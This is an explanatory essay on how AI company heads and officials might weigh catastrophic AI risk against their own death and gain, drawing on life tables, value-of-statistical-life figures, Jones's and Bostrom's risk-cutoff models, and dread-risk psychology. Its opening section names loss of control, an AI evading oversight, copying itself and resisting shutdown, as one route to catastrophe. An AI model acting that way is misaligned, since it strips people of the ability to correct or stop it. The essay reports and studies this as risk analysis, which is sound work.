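# How executives and officials weigh the risk of an AI catastrophe against their own death and their own gain

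## The two risks, the people who decide, and the question

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes deaths on a global scale, up to human extinction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes the two routes that experts mostly have in mind. People might use very capable AI as a weapon, for instance to make a biological agent that they could not have made without it. Or people might lose control of the AI, if a system evaded oversight, copied itself and resisted shutdown. Insiders often state a "p(doom)", their best guess at the probability of such a catastrophe. No scientific method can settle the number, and people who use the term disagree about what counts as doom. Some mean only extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a future in which people survive but no longer run things.

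Official and academic definitions of "catastrophe" differ even more. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), which regulates developers of the most advanced models, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which polled 272 AI experts, sets it at more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to society. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts a definition of loss of control under which "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible", and adds that this need not end in extinction.

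The larger a catastrophe, the more likely it is to kill the person deciding. In a world of about 8 billion people, an event that killed one million at random would give each person a 1 in 8,000 chance of dying. A minister therefore has almost no personal stake in an event at California's threshold of 50 casualties, but has as much at stake as anyone in an extinction.

### Who can raise or lower the risk

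A few hundred people hold most of the direct influence. The heads of AI companies choose how fast to build, how long to test and when to release. Their boards can approve or delay those plans, or replace the company's head. Legislators write the legal duties and penalties, and regulators decide how strictly to enforce them. Ministers decide which bills to back and what to negotiate with other countries.

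In 2025, several companies tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment of the science for governments (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The companies added safeguards and released the models. In each case somebody had to judge that the remaining risk was small enough. Twelve companies published or updated documents in 2025 on how they plan to manage such risks, but most of this remained voluntary, so much depends on the judgement of the people in charge. Officials face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". If they act early they may entrench rules that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data they may leave the public exposed.

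The experts whom Saeri and colleagues polled gave AI developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies the most responsibility for dealing with AI risks, and judged users and the general public the most vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues treat this mismatch as a form of moral hazard, meaning that the people who could prevent the harm are not the ones who would suffer it. That seems right for fraud or lost jobs, but in an extinction the chief executive and the regulator would die too. This alone should make them somewhat careful. How careful depends on how a person's own death compares with the rest of what is at stake.

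### A 45-year-old's next ten years

Personal mortality risk is the chance that a given person dies in a given period, from any cause. Official life tables provide this risk. A life table takes an imaginary group of 100,000 newborns, applies one year's death rates to them at every age, and counts how many survive to each age. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) has 95,262 of the group reaching 45 and 91,648 reaching 55, so 3.8% of those alive at 45 die within ten years. The figure is 4.7% for men and 2.8% for women. The Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, which uses 2023 data, gives slightly higher risks of 5.0% for men and 3.0% for women. These figures cover the whole population, and rich people tend to live longer, so the risk for a 45-year-old chief executive is probably lower.

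Now suppose there is also a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone in the same decade. The 10% is an illustration, but people in the industry use similar numbers. The New Indian Express' *'AI could kill us by decade-end'* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance above 10% over the next decade. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. But that survey question set no ten-year limit and counted permanent disempowerment along with extinction, so the answers are not estimates of anyone's chance of dying.

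If the two risks are independent, an individual's combined risk of death is 13.4%, because the chance of surviving both is 0.962 × 0.90, or 0.866. The AI risk is more than two and a half times the ordinary one, but many people already face a risk that large. By the same life table, an American man of 55 has a 10.1% chance of dying before he is 65, and American Indian and Alaska Native people have a 10.6% chance of dying between 45 and 55. People in these groups take jobs and make plans. Someone who thought of an AI catastrophe purely as a personal hazard could regard it as equivalent to being 15 to 20 years older, since 13.4% is roughly the ten-year risk of an American in their early sixties.

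For everyone else, the two risks are very different. Ordinary deaths are largely independent of each other, since one person's heart attack does not cause a stranger's, but deaths from a catastrophe happen together or not at all. The difference is clear in a group, here 100,000 people aged 45.

| Over ten years | Ordinary causes | 10% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given person dies | 3.8% | 10% |
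| Average number of deaths to expect | about 3,800 | 10,000 |
| Likely range of outcomes | nearly always 3,600 to 4,000 deaths | no deaths (90%) or 100,000 deaths (10%) |
| Chance that two given people both die | 0.14% | 10% |

Ordinary deaths are not entirely independent, because epidemics and wars kill people in clusters. Arias and colleagues list the decline in COVID-19 deaths among the main reasons American life expectancy rose in 2024. Still, in any ordinary decade most people survive and can bring up the children of those who died and take over their work. The last row of the table shows that two 45-year-old parents have about one chance in 700 of both dying from ordinary causes within ten years, and one in ten of both dying in the catastrophe, which would also kill their children.

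### Expected value and the value of a statistical life

Each average in the table is an expected value, the sum of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. For the catastrophe, that is 10% × 100,000 deaths plus 90% × 0 deaths, or 10,000 deaths. A 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people in the world amounts to 800 million expected deaths, so by this measure it is exactly as bad as the certain loss of 800 million people. Many would say extinction is worse because it also rules out every later generation. On a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, those later generations add nothing to the loss.

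Governments also put a monetary value on small risks of death, using the value of a statistical life (VSL). The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives an example. Suppose that 100,000 people would each pay an average of $100 to cut their own risk of dying in the coming year by 1 in 100,000. The group would expect one fewer death and would pay $10 million in total, which is the VSL. EPA notes that this is not what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death. The agency's default VSL is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars. The US Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, since updated). Ten million dollars is a convenient round number of about the right size.

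The same arithmetic shows that the person who decides has only a tiny share of the total stake. Suppose a company head could buy a safety measure that lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000. At a VSL of $10 million, the measure is worth $100 to the company head as protection for one life, and $34 billion to some 340 million Americans with the same VSL. Economists call the harm that falls on people other than the decision-maker an external cost, and here it makes up nearly all of the total. A very rich person might well pay a thousand times more than average for personal safety, but that $100,000 would still be a tiny fraction of $34 billion.

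The VSL is not reliable for risks much larger than this, because it comes from choices about small risks. EPA intends it for reductions of up to about 1 in 1,000 per year. Applied to a 10% risk, it gives a price of $1 million, but there is no good reason to believe that people would accept a 10% chance of death for that amount. Economic models of how much catastrophe risk a person should accept need some way around this problem.

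### Four findings and the inference from them

So far this is bookkeeping, and it assumes that people weigh deaths and probabilities consistently. Psychologists have found at least four ways in which they do not:

- People fear a hazard more when it feels uncontrollable, involuntary, fatal and able to kill many at once (dread risk).
- They value the prevention of a harm at much the same amount however many people it affects (scope insensitivity).
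- When they choose, they treat a stated probability as larger or smaller than it is (probability weighting).
- They give more help to a particular known person than to an unnamed, statistical one (the identifiable victim effect).

These effects don't all work in the same direction. Dread should make people more cautious about AI. Scope insensitivity should make eight billion deaths seem hardly worse than a far smaller number, and a future catastrophe has no identifiable victims to arouse sympathy. Probability weighting could increase or reduce caution, depending on whether a person gives a small chance too much weight or treats it as zero. The claim that psychology shows leaders underrate the danger is based on only some of these findings.

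*Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* was an early attempt to apply this kind of research to the end of the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in California, wrote it as a chapter for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, and his draft of August 2006 already contains the argument. He goes through about ten known errors of judgement, including scope insensitivity, and asks how each would affect someone thinking about extinction. He begins with self-interest, arguing that even reckless people and companies "require a world in which to achieve their goals", so if humanity destroys itself, it will probably do so by mistake.

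Yudkowsky also suggests why people might overlook that human extinction would include their own death and the deaths of their family and friends. He argues that people respond to descriptions of events, and that they associate the phrase "extinction of humanity" with novels and prophecies. People who would be horrified to hear that their child had cancer "will discuss the extinction of humanity with perfect calm". He doesn't expect the size of the stakes to help, since experimenters who offered large payments, in one case worth three months' salary, commonly found that errors in judgment persisted.

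This is suggestive, and the chapter is frank about its limits. Yudkowsky calls the remark about calm an anecdotal observation, and notes that nobody had yet built up an experimental literature on the psychology of existential risk. What he did was carry over results from other subjects, such as how much people would pay to keep birds from drowning in oil ponds. To get from results like these to a prediction about a chief executive or a minister, one needs three premises:

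1. Ordinary subjects, in experiments and surveys, show the effect.
2. Decisions about advanced AI have the features that trigger the effect.
3. Executives and officials respond to those features as the ordinary subjects did.

If all three premises hold, the people in charge of AI will tend to misjudge the risk in the direction that the effect predicts. Each premise needs its own evidence, and may hold for one effect but not another. The decision about AI may also not resemble the experiments. A typical subject reads about a harm to strangers and is told its probability. The head of an AI company has no agreed probability, would die along with the strangers, and may become enormously rich if all goes well.

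It is just as uncertain whether leaders resemble ordinary subjects, since they have experience and expert staff and seldom decide alone. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insurance for the most advanced AI, notes that most studies of bias look at consumers or do not separate them from firms, but reports that research on managers finds the same biases inside companies. Expertise does not seem to offer much protection either. In one study that Yudkowsky describes, seven internationally known engineers each predicted the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation fail, giving a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the right answer. None of the seven ranges contained it. This is fairly good evidence that experts can be overconfident, but much weaker evidence that they neglect scope or respond to identifiable victims, because the study did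 not test for either.

A leader who behaves as the psychology predicts may not be making a mistake. If a company head goes ahead believing there is a 10% chance of killing everyone, scope insensitivity may have weakened their response to eight billion deaths. Or they may have accurately compared a large personal gain with a 10% chance of their own death, and given no weight to anyone else. An observer would see the same behavior in both cases, but better information might correct the bias and would not change the selfishness. Yudkowsky advises anyone tempted to allege bias to find the factual errors first, and asks, "If there are no factual errors, then what matters the psychology?" To tell bias from selfishness, we need to know how much risk a selfish person with no biases would accept.

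## How much catastrophe risk a self-interested person should accept

Advanced AI could make a purely self-interested person richer and might let them live much longer, but it could also kill them. If they reason perfectly about probabilities, their risk cutoff is the highest probability of catastrophe at which they would still take the gamble. If a leader knowingly accepts a higher probability, concern for their own life and comfort cannot explain the choice, which would be a reason to look for a bias.

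### A cutoff for money alone

Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, derives such a cutoff. An economist at Stanford, he compares two futures. In one, people do without advanced AI and consumption per person grows by 2% a year, as it has in the United States for 150 years. In the other, AI raises growth to 10% a year, but at the moment people adopt it there is a probability δ that everyone dies. Adopting it is worthwhile if

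(1 − δ) × value of the future with AI > value of the future without AI

and the cutoff is the δ at which the two sides are equal:

δ* = 1 − (value without AI ÷ value with AI).

The two values depend on how good it is to be alive at all, compared with being richer. Jones estimates this from the value of a statistical life (VSL). A 40-year-old American with a VSL of $10 million and 40 years left values each year at about $250,000, roughly six times average consumption of $40,000. So a year at today's living standard gets a value of 6, on a scale where being dead is 0.

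The value of being richer depends on gamma, which measures how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable as a person gets richer. Economists call gamma risk aversion, because a person who gains little from extra money has little reason to gamble for it. At gamma 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. At gamma 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and at gamma 3, a quarter as much. With gamma at 2, a year of life is worth 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's average. A year is therefore worth 6 at today's average consumption, 6.5 at twice that and 6.9 at ten times, and its value stays below 7 however much consumption rises.

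The last step is to add up the years. Jones assumes a 1% chance of dying each year, which means a life expectancy of 100, and takes off another 1% a year because people care less about the distant future. At gamma 2 the sums are:

- without AI: 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 350 − 25 = 325
- with AI: 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 350 − 8.3 = 341.7

The 350 is the value of living at the ceiling from the start, and the amount subtracted is the value a person misses before reaching it. The cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. Jones presents this as the choice of a planner who adds up everyone's welfare, but everyone in the model faces the same odds, so the result also holds for one selfish person who discounts the future at the same rate.

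Jones repeats the calculation for other values of gamma, for an AI that also halves the death rate, and for a "singularity" in which consumption immediately becomes infinite.

| Risk cutoff | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma 1.01 (near log utility) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| Gamma 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
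| Gamma 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

The choice of gamma affects the cutoff far more than the amount of money does. At gamma 2, going from 10% growth to infinite consumption raises the cutoff only from 4.9% to 7.1%, because there is so little left to gain. At gamma 1 or below there is no ceiling, so a person should accept any risk short of certain death in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of the economic literature uses values above 1. It is reasonable to prefer the lower two rows on that basis, but the preference rests on how implausible the alternative looks rather than on observed choices about extinction.

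In a simpler version of the model, each year of 10% growth carries a 1% chance of extinction. A person with gamma 2 should then stop after four and a half years, when consumption is 57% higher and the total risk is 4%. With log utility, they should continue for 40 years, until consumption is 55 times higher and the total risk is one in three. If the yearly risk is 2%, neither should start. Jones made up the 1% and 2% for illustration, and experts could easily disagree by that much.

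Jones also points out that rich people should be less willing to gamble than poor people. Suppose a company head consumes a hundred times the average, about $4 million a year, and otherwise has the same preferences as everyone else. With gamma at 2, the formula gives a cutoff of about 0.05%, or 1 in 2,100, for 10% growth. Even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 0.07%. The conclusion again depends on gamma, since log utility would raise the cutoff for 10% growth to about 26%. But a rich person who wants AI only for the extra consumption would need unusual tastes to accept a 10% chance of death.

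### Why longer life changes the answer

When gamma is 3, halving the death rate raises the cutoff for acceptable risk from 1.9% to 26.5%, which no amount of extra consumption could do. Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". Lower mortality adds years of life, which are what a catastrophe would take away, whereas extra consumption can raise utility only up to a ceiling.

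Most of the effect comes from discounting future years less. When the yearly death rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, the future loses 1.5% of its value a year instead of 2%, which makes a constant stream of good years worth a third more. That alone justifies accepting a 25% risk of catastrophe, even for rich people. For a company head who consumes a hundred times the average, the highest acceptable risk rises from 0.05% to 25%, so nearly the whole selfish case for taking the risk is the hope of a longer life.

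A life expectancy of 100 is generous for an adult today. With 40 remaining years and gamma at 2, the formula's cutoff for money alone hardly changes, at 5.6%. The cutoff with a halved death rate rises from 29% to 40%, so people with less time left have more reason to risk catastrophe for a cure for ageing.

### Forty years against 1,400

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes this much further. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people, and Bostrom assumes that it could develop treatments which keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have a yearly death rate of about 0.07%. At that rate for life, a person could expect to live about 1,400 years. Without superintelligence the average person alive has about 40 years left. If launching it brings a probability x that everyone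 dies immediately, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. Bostrom compares this to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

The result depends on the assumption that AI would raise remaining life expectancy to 1,400 years. If AI raised it only from 40 years to 60, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the cutoff would be 33%, which is still high. If life after AI were also twice as good, the cutoff would be 67%. With no gain in length or quality, it would be zero.

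Bostrom writes that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". He has also warned that it could be highly misleading to call a 97% risk acceptable based on this inequality. The inequality is meant only to show when life expectancy goes up, and it leaves out much that a sensible person would consider, including who gains and whether the thousandth year of life is worth as much as the fiftieth.

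Bostrom's later models include some of what the simple one leaves out. One adds a discount rate of 3% a year, which gives distant centuries much less weight. By the same method as before, 1,400 years are then worth about 33 years and 40 years are worth about 18, so the cutoff drops from 97% to 44%. Similarly, in Bostrom's tables, if the risk is 50% and will never improve, discounting changes the best choice from launching at once to never launching. But when life after the launch is much better as well as longer, discounting can instead favour launching earlier, because an impatient person wants the better life sooner.

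In another model, extra years are worth somewhat less as a life gets longer. Its parameter is also called gamma, but it applies to length of life rather than consumption. Bostrom sets it at 0.26, based on studies in health economics. When his tables combine this with 3% discounting and a life twice as good, launching is still better than never launching at a 50% risk, but not at 80%. A gamma of 0.26 is mild. On its own, it would lower the 97% cutoff only to about 93%, and someone with that preference would accept a 40% chance of dying now in exchange for doubling their remaining years. Bostrom says few people would accept a 50% chance of death on those terms, and it isn't obvious that many more would accept 40%.

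The probability of life extension affects the cutoff much more with discounting than without it. Suppose a successful launch has only a one in ten chance of bringing 1,400-year lives and otherwise leaves people with 40 years. The undiscounted cutoff is still 77%, because a tenth of 1,400 years is 140 years. With 3% discounting, it is 7%. The very high cutoffs therefore apply only to someone who cares about their life in the year 3000 nearly as much as their life next year. Some people may feel that way, but most don't save for a pension as if they did.

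### Waiting for a safer launch

A patient facing risky surgery can often wait for a better surgeon. The cutoffs so far assume a choice between now and never, and this makes them much too high as a guide to what a selfish person should do now. If safety research is lowering the risk, waiting a year costs such a person a 2.5% chance of dying of something else first, on Bostrom's figure of 40 remaining years, but makes the eventual launch safer. The best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

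(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate now (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is how fast the risk is falling. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk every year, a selfish person should launch once the risk is down to about 19%. If it removes half each year, they should hold out for about 3%. If it removes only 1%, waiting achieves little and they should go ahead at 69%. The person is as selfish as before and still hopes for 1,400 years, yet the option of waiting has brought the cutoff down from 97% to somewhere between 3% and 69%.

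The best delays in Bostrom's tables are mostly short. With a starting risk of 20% and progress of 10% a year, the best delay is about eight months, or 2.6 years with a 3% discount rate. With a starting risk of 50%, it is nine years, or eleven with discounting. With a starting risk of 1%, waiting isn't worthwhile unless progress is extremely fast.

Bostrom expects safety work to speed up once researchers have the finished system. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% a year for the next year, and then more slowly. The best plan in that scenario is to build the system and then pause before releasing it widely. The pause lasts under four months if the risk starts at 5%, and 1.3 years if it starts at 20% or 50%. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The rates are assumptions, and nobody has measured how quickly safety research lowers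 the chance of extinction.

Medicine may also lengthen lives without superintelligence, which would make waiting less dangerous. When Bostrom assumes that the ordinary death rate falls to 1 in 1,400 before the launch, the best pause in the 50% case grows from 1.3 years to 6.3. He thinks such a fall is unlikely to come quickly, since new treatments need long trials and then have to reach billions of people. The same delays would apply to treatments that a superintelligence invents, so an 80-year-old who hopes to benefit would need the trials to go fast as well as the launch to go well.

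In all these models, a single decision-maker controls when AI is launched, but a company head with rivals lacks that control. If a competitor would launch anyway, delaying may do little for the company head's own safety. Bostrom also lists many ways attempts to pause could backfire, such as by driving the work into secret programmes. He considers it more promising for a leading company to give up some of its lead to take precautions.

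### The price of a 1% risk

People can also spend money to make AI safer, whether or not they can delay it. *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025) assumes that AI is coming. If the value of a statistical life is $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger falls within the next 10 to 20 years, avoiding it could justify spending 5% to 10% of income every year.

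Using the VSL requires less extrapolation for a 1% risk than for a 10% risk, because 1% spread over ten years is about 1 in 1,000 a year, which is at the upper end of the EPA's range.

How much to spend also depends on how much risk the money can remove. In Jones's main case, the risk is 1% over a decade. Spending could remove at most half of it, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter. The best level of spending is still 15.8% of GDP a year, even with no weight on later generations. It falls to 8.3% if the VSL is only $5 million, or if the risk is only 0.5%. Jones also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions and got an average of 8.1%. In a third of them, the best amount was zero because the risk was very low or money could do little about it. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic in response to a mortality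 risk of around 0.3%.

This calculation is selfish, but it measures what people would gain if everyone paid. Nearly all the benefit of one person's payment goes to others, so a purely selfish executive could support a tax for AI safety and still refuse to slow down their own company.

### Other people's survival

A benchmark for selfishness should leave out future people, since a selfish person doesn't care about them, but this is a serious omission if anyone uses the number to decide policy. Bostrom adopts a person-affecting view for this paper and leaves the interests of later generations for future work. He cites his own earlier finding that very long delays can be worthwhile for the sake of those generations if they make extinction less likely. In an online discussion of the paper, he said he would endorse the person-affecting view only as one possible part of a more complicated position,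 not as the whole truth.

Counting future people doesn't always lower the cutoff. Jones gave the future more weight in the case of infinite consumption at gamma 2. Without longer lives, the cutoff fell from 7.1% to 3.1%, and it would approach zero with no discounting. But when AI also halved the death rate, the cutoff rose from 30% to 91%, because later generations would live longer too. The 91% comes from an extreme setting, in which the effective discount rate is 0.55% a year without AI and 0.05% with it, making the future eleven times as valuable. A simpler example in the same paper, with a fixed number of births and twice the lifespan, gives a cutoff of 50%. Jones also assumes that the planner must choose between AI now and never. A planner who cared about the next thousand generations and could wait would have good reason to wait.

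Most people care whether others outlive them, even when they aren't thinking about future generations. In *Full speed ahead!*, a 2026 reply to Bostrom, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that the models reduce people to their own well-being. Bostrom does discuss concern for relatives. An old person may want a later launch for a grandchild's sake, but the grandchild may want an earlier one for the grandparent's sake, and he thinks the two roughly cancel out. Häggström answers that this covers only people alive today, and that he also cares about those who come later. He also objects that nobody has asked the public for its consent. He guesses, without citing a survey, that ordinary people asked what chance of being killed by AI they would accept for a life of 1,000 years would not say 95%, or 20%, or even 1%, and would think the question absurd.

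The argument that concern for relatives cancels out is also incomplete, because it is about when to launch and leaves out the difference between dying and dying together with everyone you love. Suppose someone values the survival of everyone else as much as 40 more years of their own life. In the modest case, the comparison of 40 years with 60 becomes one of 80 with 100, and the cutoff falls from 33% to 20%. With 1,400 years at stake, it only falls from 97% to 94%. To lower it to 10%, they would have to value everyone else's survival at about 12,000 years of their own life. Many parents might say they do, but then it makes little sense to start the calculation from their own life expectancy.

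Jones raises a related problem with his model, in which the certain death of 10% of the population is as bad as a 10% chance of extinction because each person has a 10% chance of dying either way. He says many people instinctively disagree, and that taking that intuition seriously could lower the cutoffs. Bostrom's 97% has the same problem. He says in a footnote that his probability could be read as the expected share of humanity that dies. A launch certain to kill 96% of people and give the rest 1,400 years would then also satisfy the inequality. Hardly anyone would approve of that, and a 96% chance of extinction is worse in at least one way, since it would probably leave nobody to carry on. But the two are the same for a selfish person who doesn't know whether they would survive.

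### Going ahead at 10%

A company head who believes there is a 10% chance of killing everyone, and goes ahead only to gain more consumption, is accepting too much risk at gamma 2 or above. For someone already very rich, 10% is about 200 times too much. If they sincerely expect AI to halve their yearly chance of dying, 10% is well within the cutoff, and the decision can be explained without bias. They might still be launching too soon, because on Bostrom's figures a selfish person who starts at 10% should wait about a year and a half if safety work halves the risk every year. An observer would therefore need to know how much longer this person expects to live if all goes well, and how much safer they think a delay would make the launch, before calling the decision biased.

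## Dread: why some ways of dying frighten more than others

The selfish person in Jones's and Bostrom's models considers a 10% chance of dying from AI exactly as bad as a 10% chance of dying from heart disease. Most people don't treat hazards this way. In the 1970s three psychologists in Oregon, Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein, began to measure which hazards frighten people more than the death toll suggests. Nuclear power was their main example, because much of the public feared it and most technical experts did not.

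### Thirty hazards and nine scales

In *Rating the Risks*, an early account of this work, the three researchers asked members of the League of Women Voters, students, members of a business club, and experts in risk assessment to judge the risk of 30 activities and technologies, including power mowers, football, handguns, and nuclear power. Each person gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so a score of 200 meant an item was twenty times as risky as the least risky one. They also rated every item on nine scales, including whether people face the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, how new it is, how well science understands it, and whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers.

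The experts' risk scores followed the number of deaths per year so closely that the experts seem to have treated risk and yearly deaths as the same thing. Laypeople's scores followed yearly deaths only moderately. League members and students ranked nuclear power the riskiest of the 30, while the experts thought it much less risky. One reason is that laypeople had a very bad year in mind. Almost 40% of them expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the next year were disastrous, and over 25% expected at least 100,000. An official safety study had estimated that the worst credible accident would kill 3,300 people, with odds of about two million to one against it happening in the coming year. That figure counts only prompt deaths, so it is not fully comparable with the estimates of laypeople who were thinking of later cancers.

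Nuclear power scored at or near the extreme on every undesirable characteristic. X-rays also involve radiation, but people rated them more voluntary, more familiar, less dreaded and less likely to kill.

Ratings on the nine scales overlapped a good deal. For example, people tended to think they could control the risks they took voluntarily. The researchers therefore used factor analysis, a statistical method that reduces many overlapping measurements to a few underlying dimensions, and found that two were enough. Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) made these dimensions widely known. One is "dread", the fear of uncontrollable hazards that can kill many people at once. A hazard scores high on the other, "unknown", if people see it as new, hard to observe, slow to show its effects and poorly understood by science. The table shows where some hazards fell around 1980.

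| | Low dread | High dread |
|---|---|---|
| Well known | bicycles, cars, power mowers | commercial aviation, coal mining, dams, nerve gas |
| Unknown | microwave ovens, antibiotics, water chlorination | nuclear reactors, DNA technology, radioactive waste |

Dread was the more important of the two for policy. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein's *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* reports that the higher a hazard scores on dread, the riskier laypeople think it is and the more strictly they want governments to regulate it.

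These results are averages, and they are much less useful for predicting what individuals think. Slovic and colleagues reanalyzed the answers of 95 laypeople to see whether those who dreaded a particular hazard most also thought it riskiest. The correlation was at least 0.2, which is still weak, for only 13 of the 30 hazards. Some of this is noise, since careless answers matter more when they aren't averaged with others. But the method is clearly better at predicting which hazards a population will fear than who will fear a given hazard, and this report concerns a few hundred particular people. Many of them are also experts or take advice from experts, and the experts' risk scores in *Rating the Risks* had no relation to any of the nine characteristics.

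### Unknown odds and large death tolls

Dread is different from ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown odds, though people often confuse the two. Suppose one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mix of the two colours. Most people who can win a prize by drawing a red ball prefer the first urn, and they still prefer it if the prize is for a black ball, although the second urn can't be the worse choice for both colours. This preference doesn't involve dread. Many people do dread flying, even though the odds of dying on a commercial flight are well known. The "unknown" dimension also differs from ambiguity aversion, because it measures what people believe about a hazard, not which gamble they would choose. Ambiguity aversion doesn't clearly favour either continuing or pausing AI development, since nobody knows the odds of a catastrophe if companies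 go ahead or the odds of a worse outcome if they pause.

Catastrophe aversion is a preference for many separate deaths over the same expected number of deaths in one event. Jones thought this intuition could lower his risk cutoffs. In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (2017), Christoph Rheinberger and Nicolas Treich reviewed studies from psychology, economics and decision science and found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it. One likely reason is that a gamble with many lives usually includes a good chance that nobody dies, which people find attractive when the alternative is certain deaths. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein also point out in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980) that people may judge the same options very differently when the description counts lives lost instead of lives saved. So it would be unwise to assume that a minister wants to pay extra to avoid a single enormous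 loss of life.

A minister who cares about fairness may even want the opposite. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed this in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), and a case with two workers is enough to see why. Under one plan, one worker will certainly die and the other is safe. Under another, each has an independent 50% chance of dying. Both plans have one expected death, and most people would call the second one fairer. Its possible results are:

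- no deaths: 25%
- one death: 50%
- two deaths: 25%

The unfair plan always results in one death, and the fair plan does too in half of cases, so the plans differ only in the other half. Anyone who prefers the fair plan, and judges results only by the number of deaths, must therefore prefer an even chance of zero or two deaths to one certain death, which is the opposite of catastrophe aversion. In larger groups too, sharing a fixed amount of risk more equally makes the total number of deaths more variable if people die independently.

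The proof depends on judging results only by the number of deaths. If the two workers drew lots, each would have a 50% chance of dying and they would never both die, which seems both fair and safe from catastrophe. But to someone who counts only deaths, drawing lots is no better than picking the victim. A person who also cares about how the victim was chosen can want fairness and dislike catastrophes without contradiction.

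An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would spread the risk of death evenly. An official who judges safety mainly by fairness between citizens might therefore object more to a factory that endangers one poor town than to a small chance of extinction. Such an official would still have a different reason to object to AI, because its profits would be spread much less evenly than the risk.

### Fear after the first hundred deaths

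People may not dread extinction much more than a far smaller disaster, because fear does not rise in proportion to the number of lives at risk. In nine experiments reported in *The Risks We Dread* (2012), the psychologists Mirta Galesic and Rocio Garcia-Retamero described hazards that could kill 10, 100 or 1,000 people and measured how afraid participants from different countries were. Fear was higher at 100 deaths than at 10, but no higher at 1,000 than at 100. When participants were asked how many deaths would cause the greatest possible fear, their median answer was also 100.

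They had predicted this because people rarely stay in active contact with more than about 100 others, and for our ancestors, losing all of them could have threatened the survivors too. The results fit this explanation but don't rule out simpler ones. For example, people who rate their fear near the top of the scale at 100 deaths can't report much more at 1,000, though the experiments used several measures.

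Nobody in these experiments considered eight billion deaths. If the pattern holds at that scale, an AI catastrophe could frighten a person as much as anything else, since it would kill their entire circle, but no more than a disaster that killed a hundred people. Dread might then make a leader take precautions against extinction, but no more than they would take against a plane crash.

### Driving instead of flying

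Besides questionnaires, there is evidence from how people behaved after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Americans flew 20% fewer miles in October 2001 than a year earlier, and 12% fewer in December. In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, the psychologist Gigerenzer (2006) estimated how many of them died because they drove instead. He compared fatal crashes in each month with that month's average for 1996 to 2000, and made a small correction because crashes in 2001 had been slightly above average even before the attacks.

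Fatal crashes exceeded this baseline in each of the next 12 months. The surplus was 1,505 crashes, which killed about 1,595 people, six times the 256 passengers who died on the four hijacked planes. Driving rose most on rural interstate highways, where people make long trips. Driving there was up 5.2% in the last three months of 2001, compared with 1% before the attacks. After a year, both driving and fatal crashes returned to normal.

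Other researchers have disputed the estimate. Su and colleagues, whose analysis is described in *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019), noted that driving in America normally grew by about 2.9% a year, roughly the increase Gigerenzer had found for all roads after the attacks. They found a significant rise in road deaths only in the Northeast, and suggested that stress was making people near the attacks drive badly. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer replied in *9/11, Act II* by comparing states. The increase in driving predicted where deaths rose, while distance from New York did not, and driving increased more in states with more highways and cars per inhabitant. This is better evidence for a switch from planes to cars than for stress. The figure of 1,595 is still rough, because other things may have changed on the roads that year.

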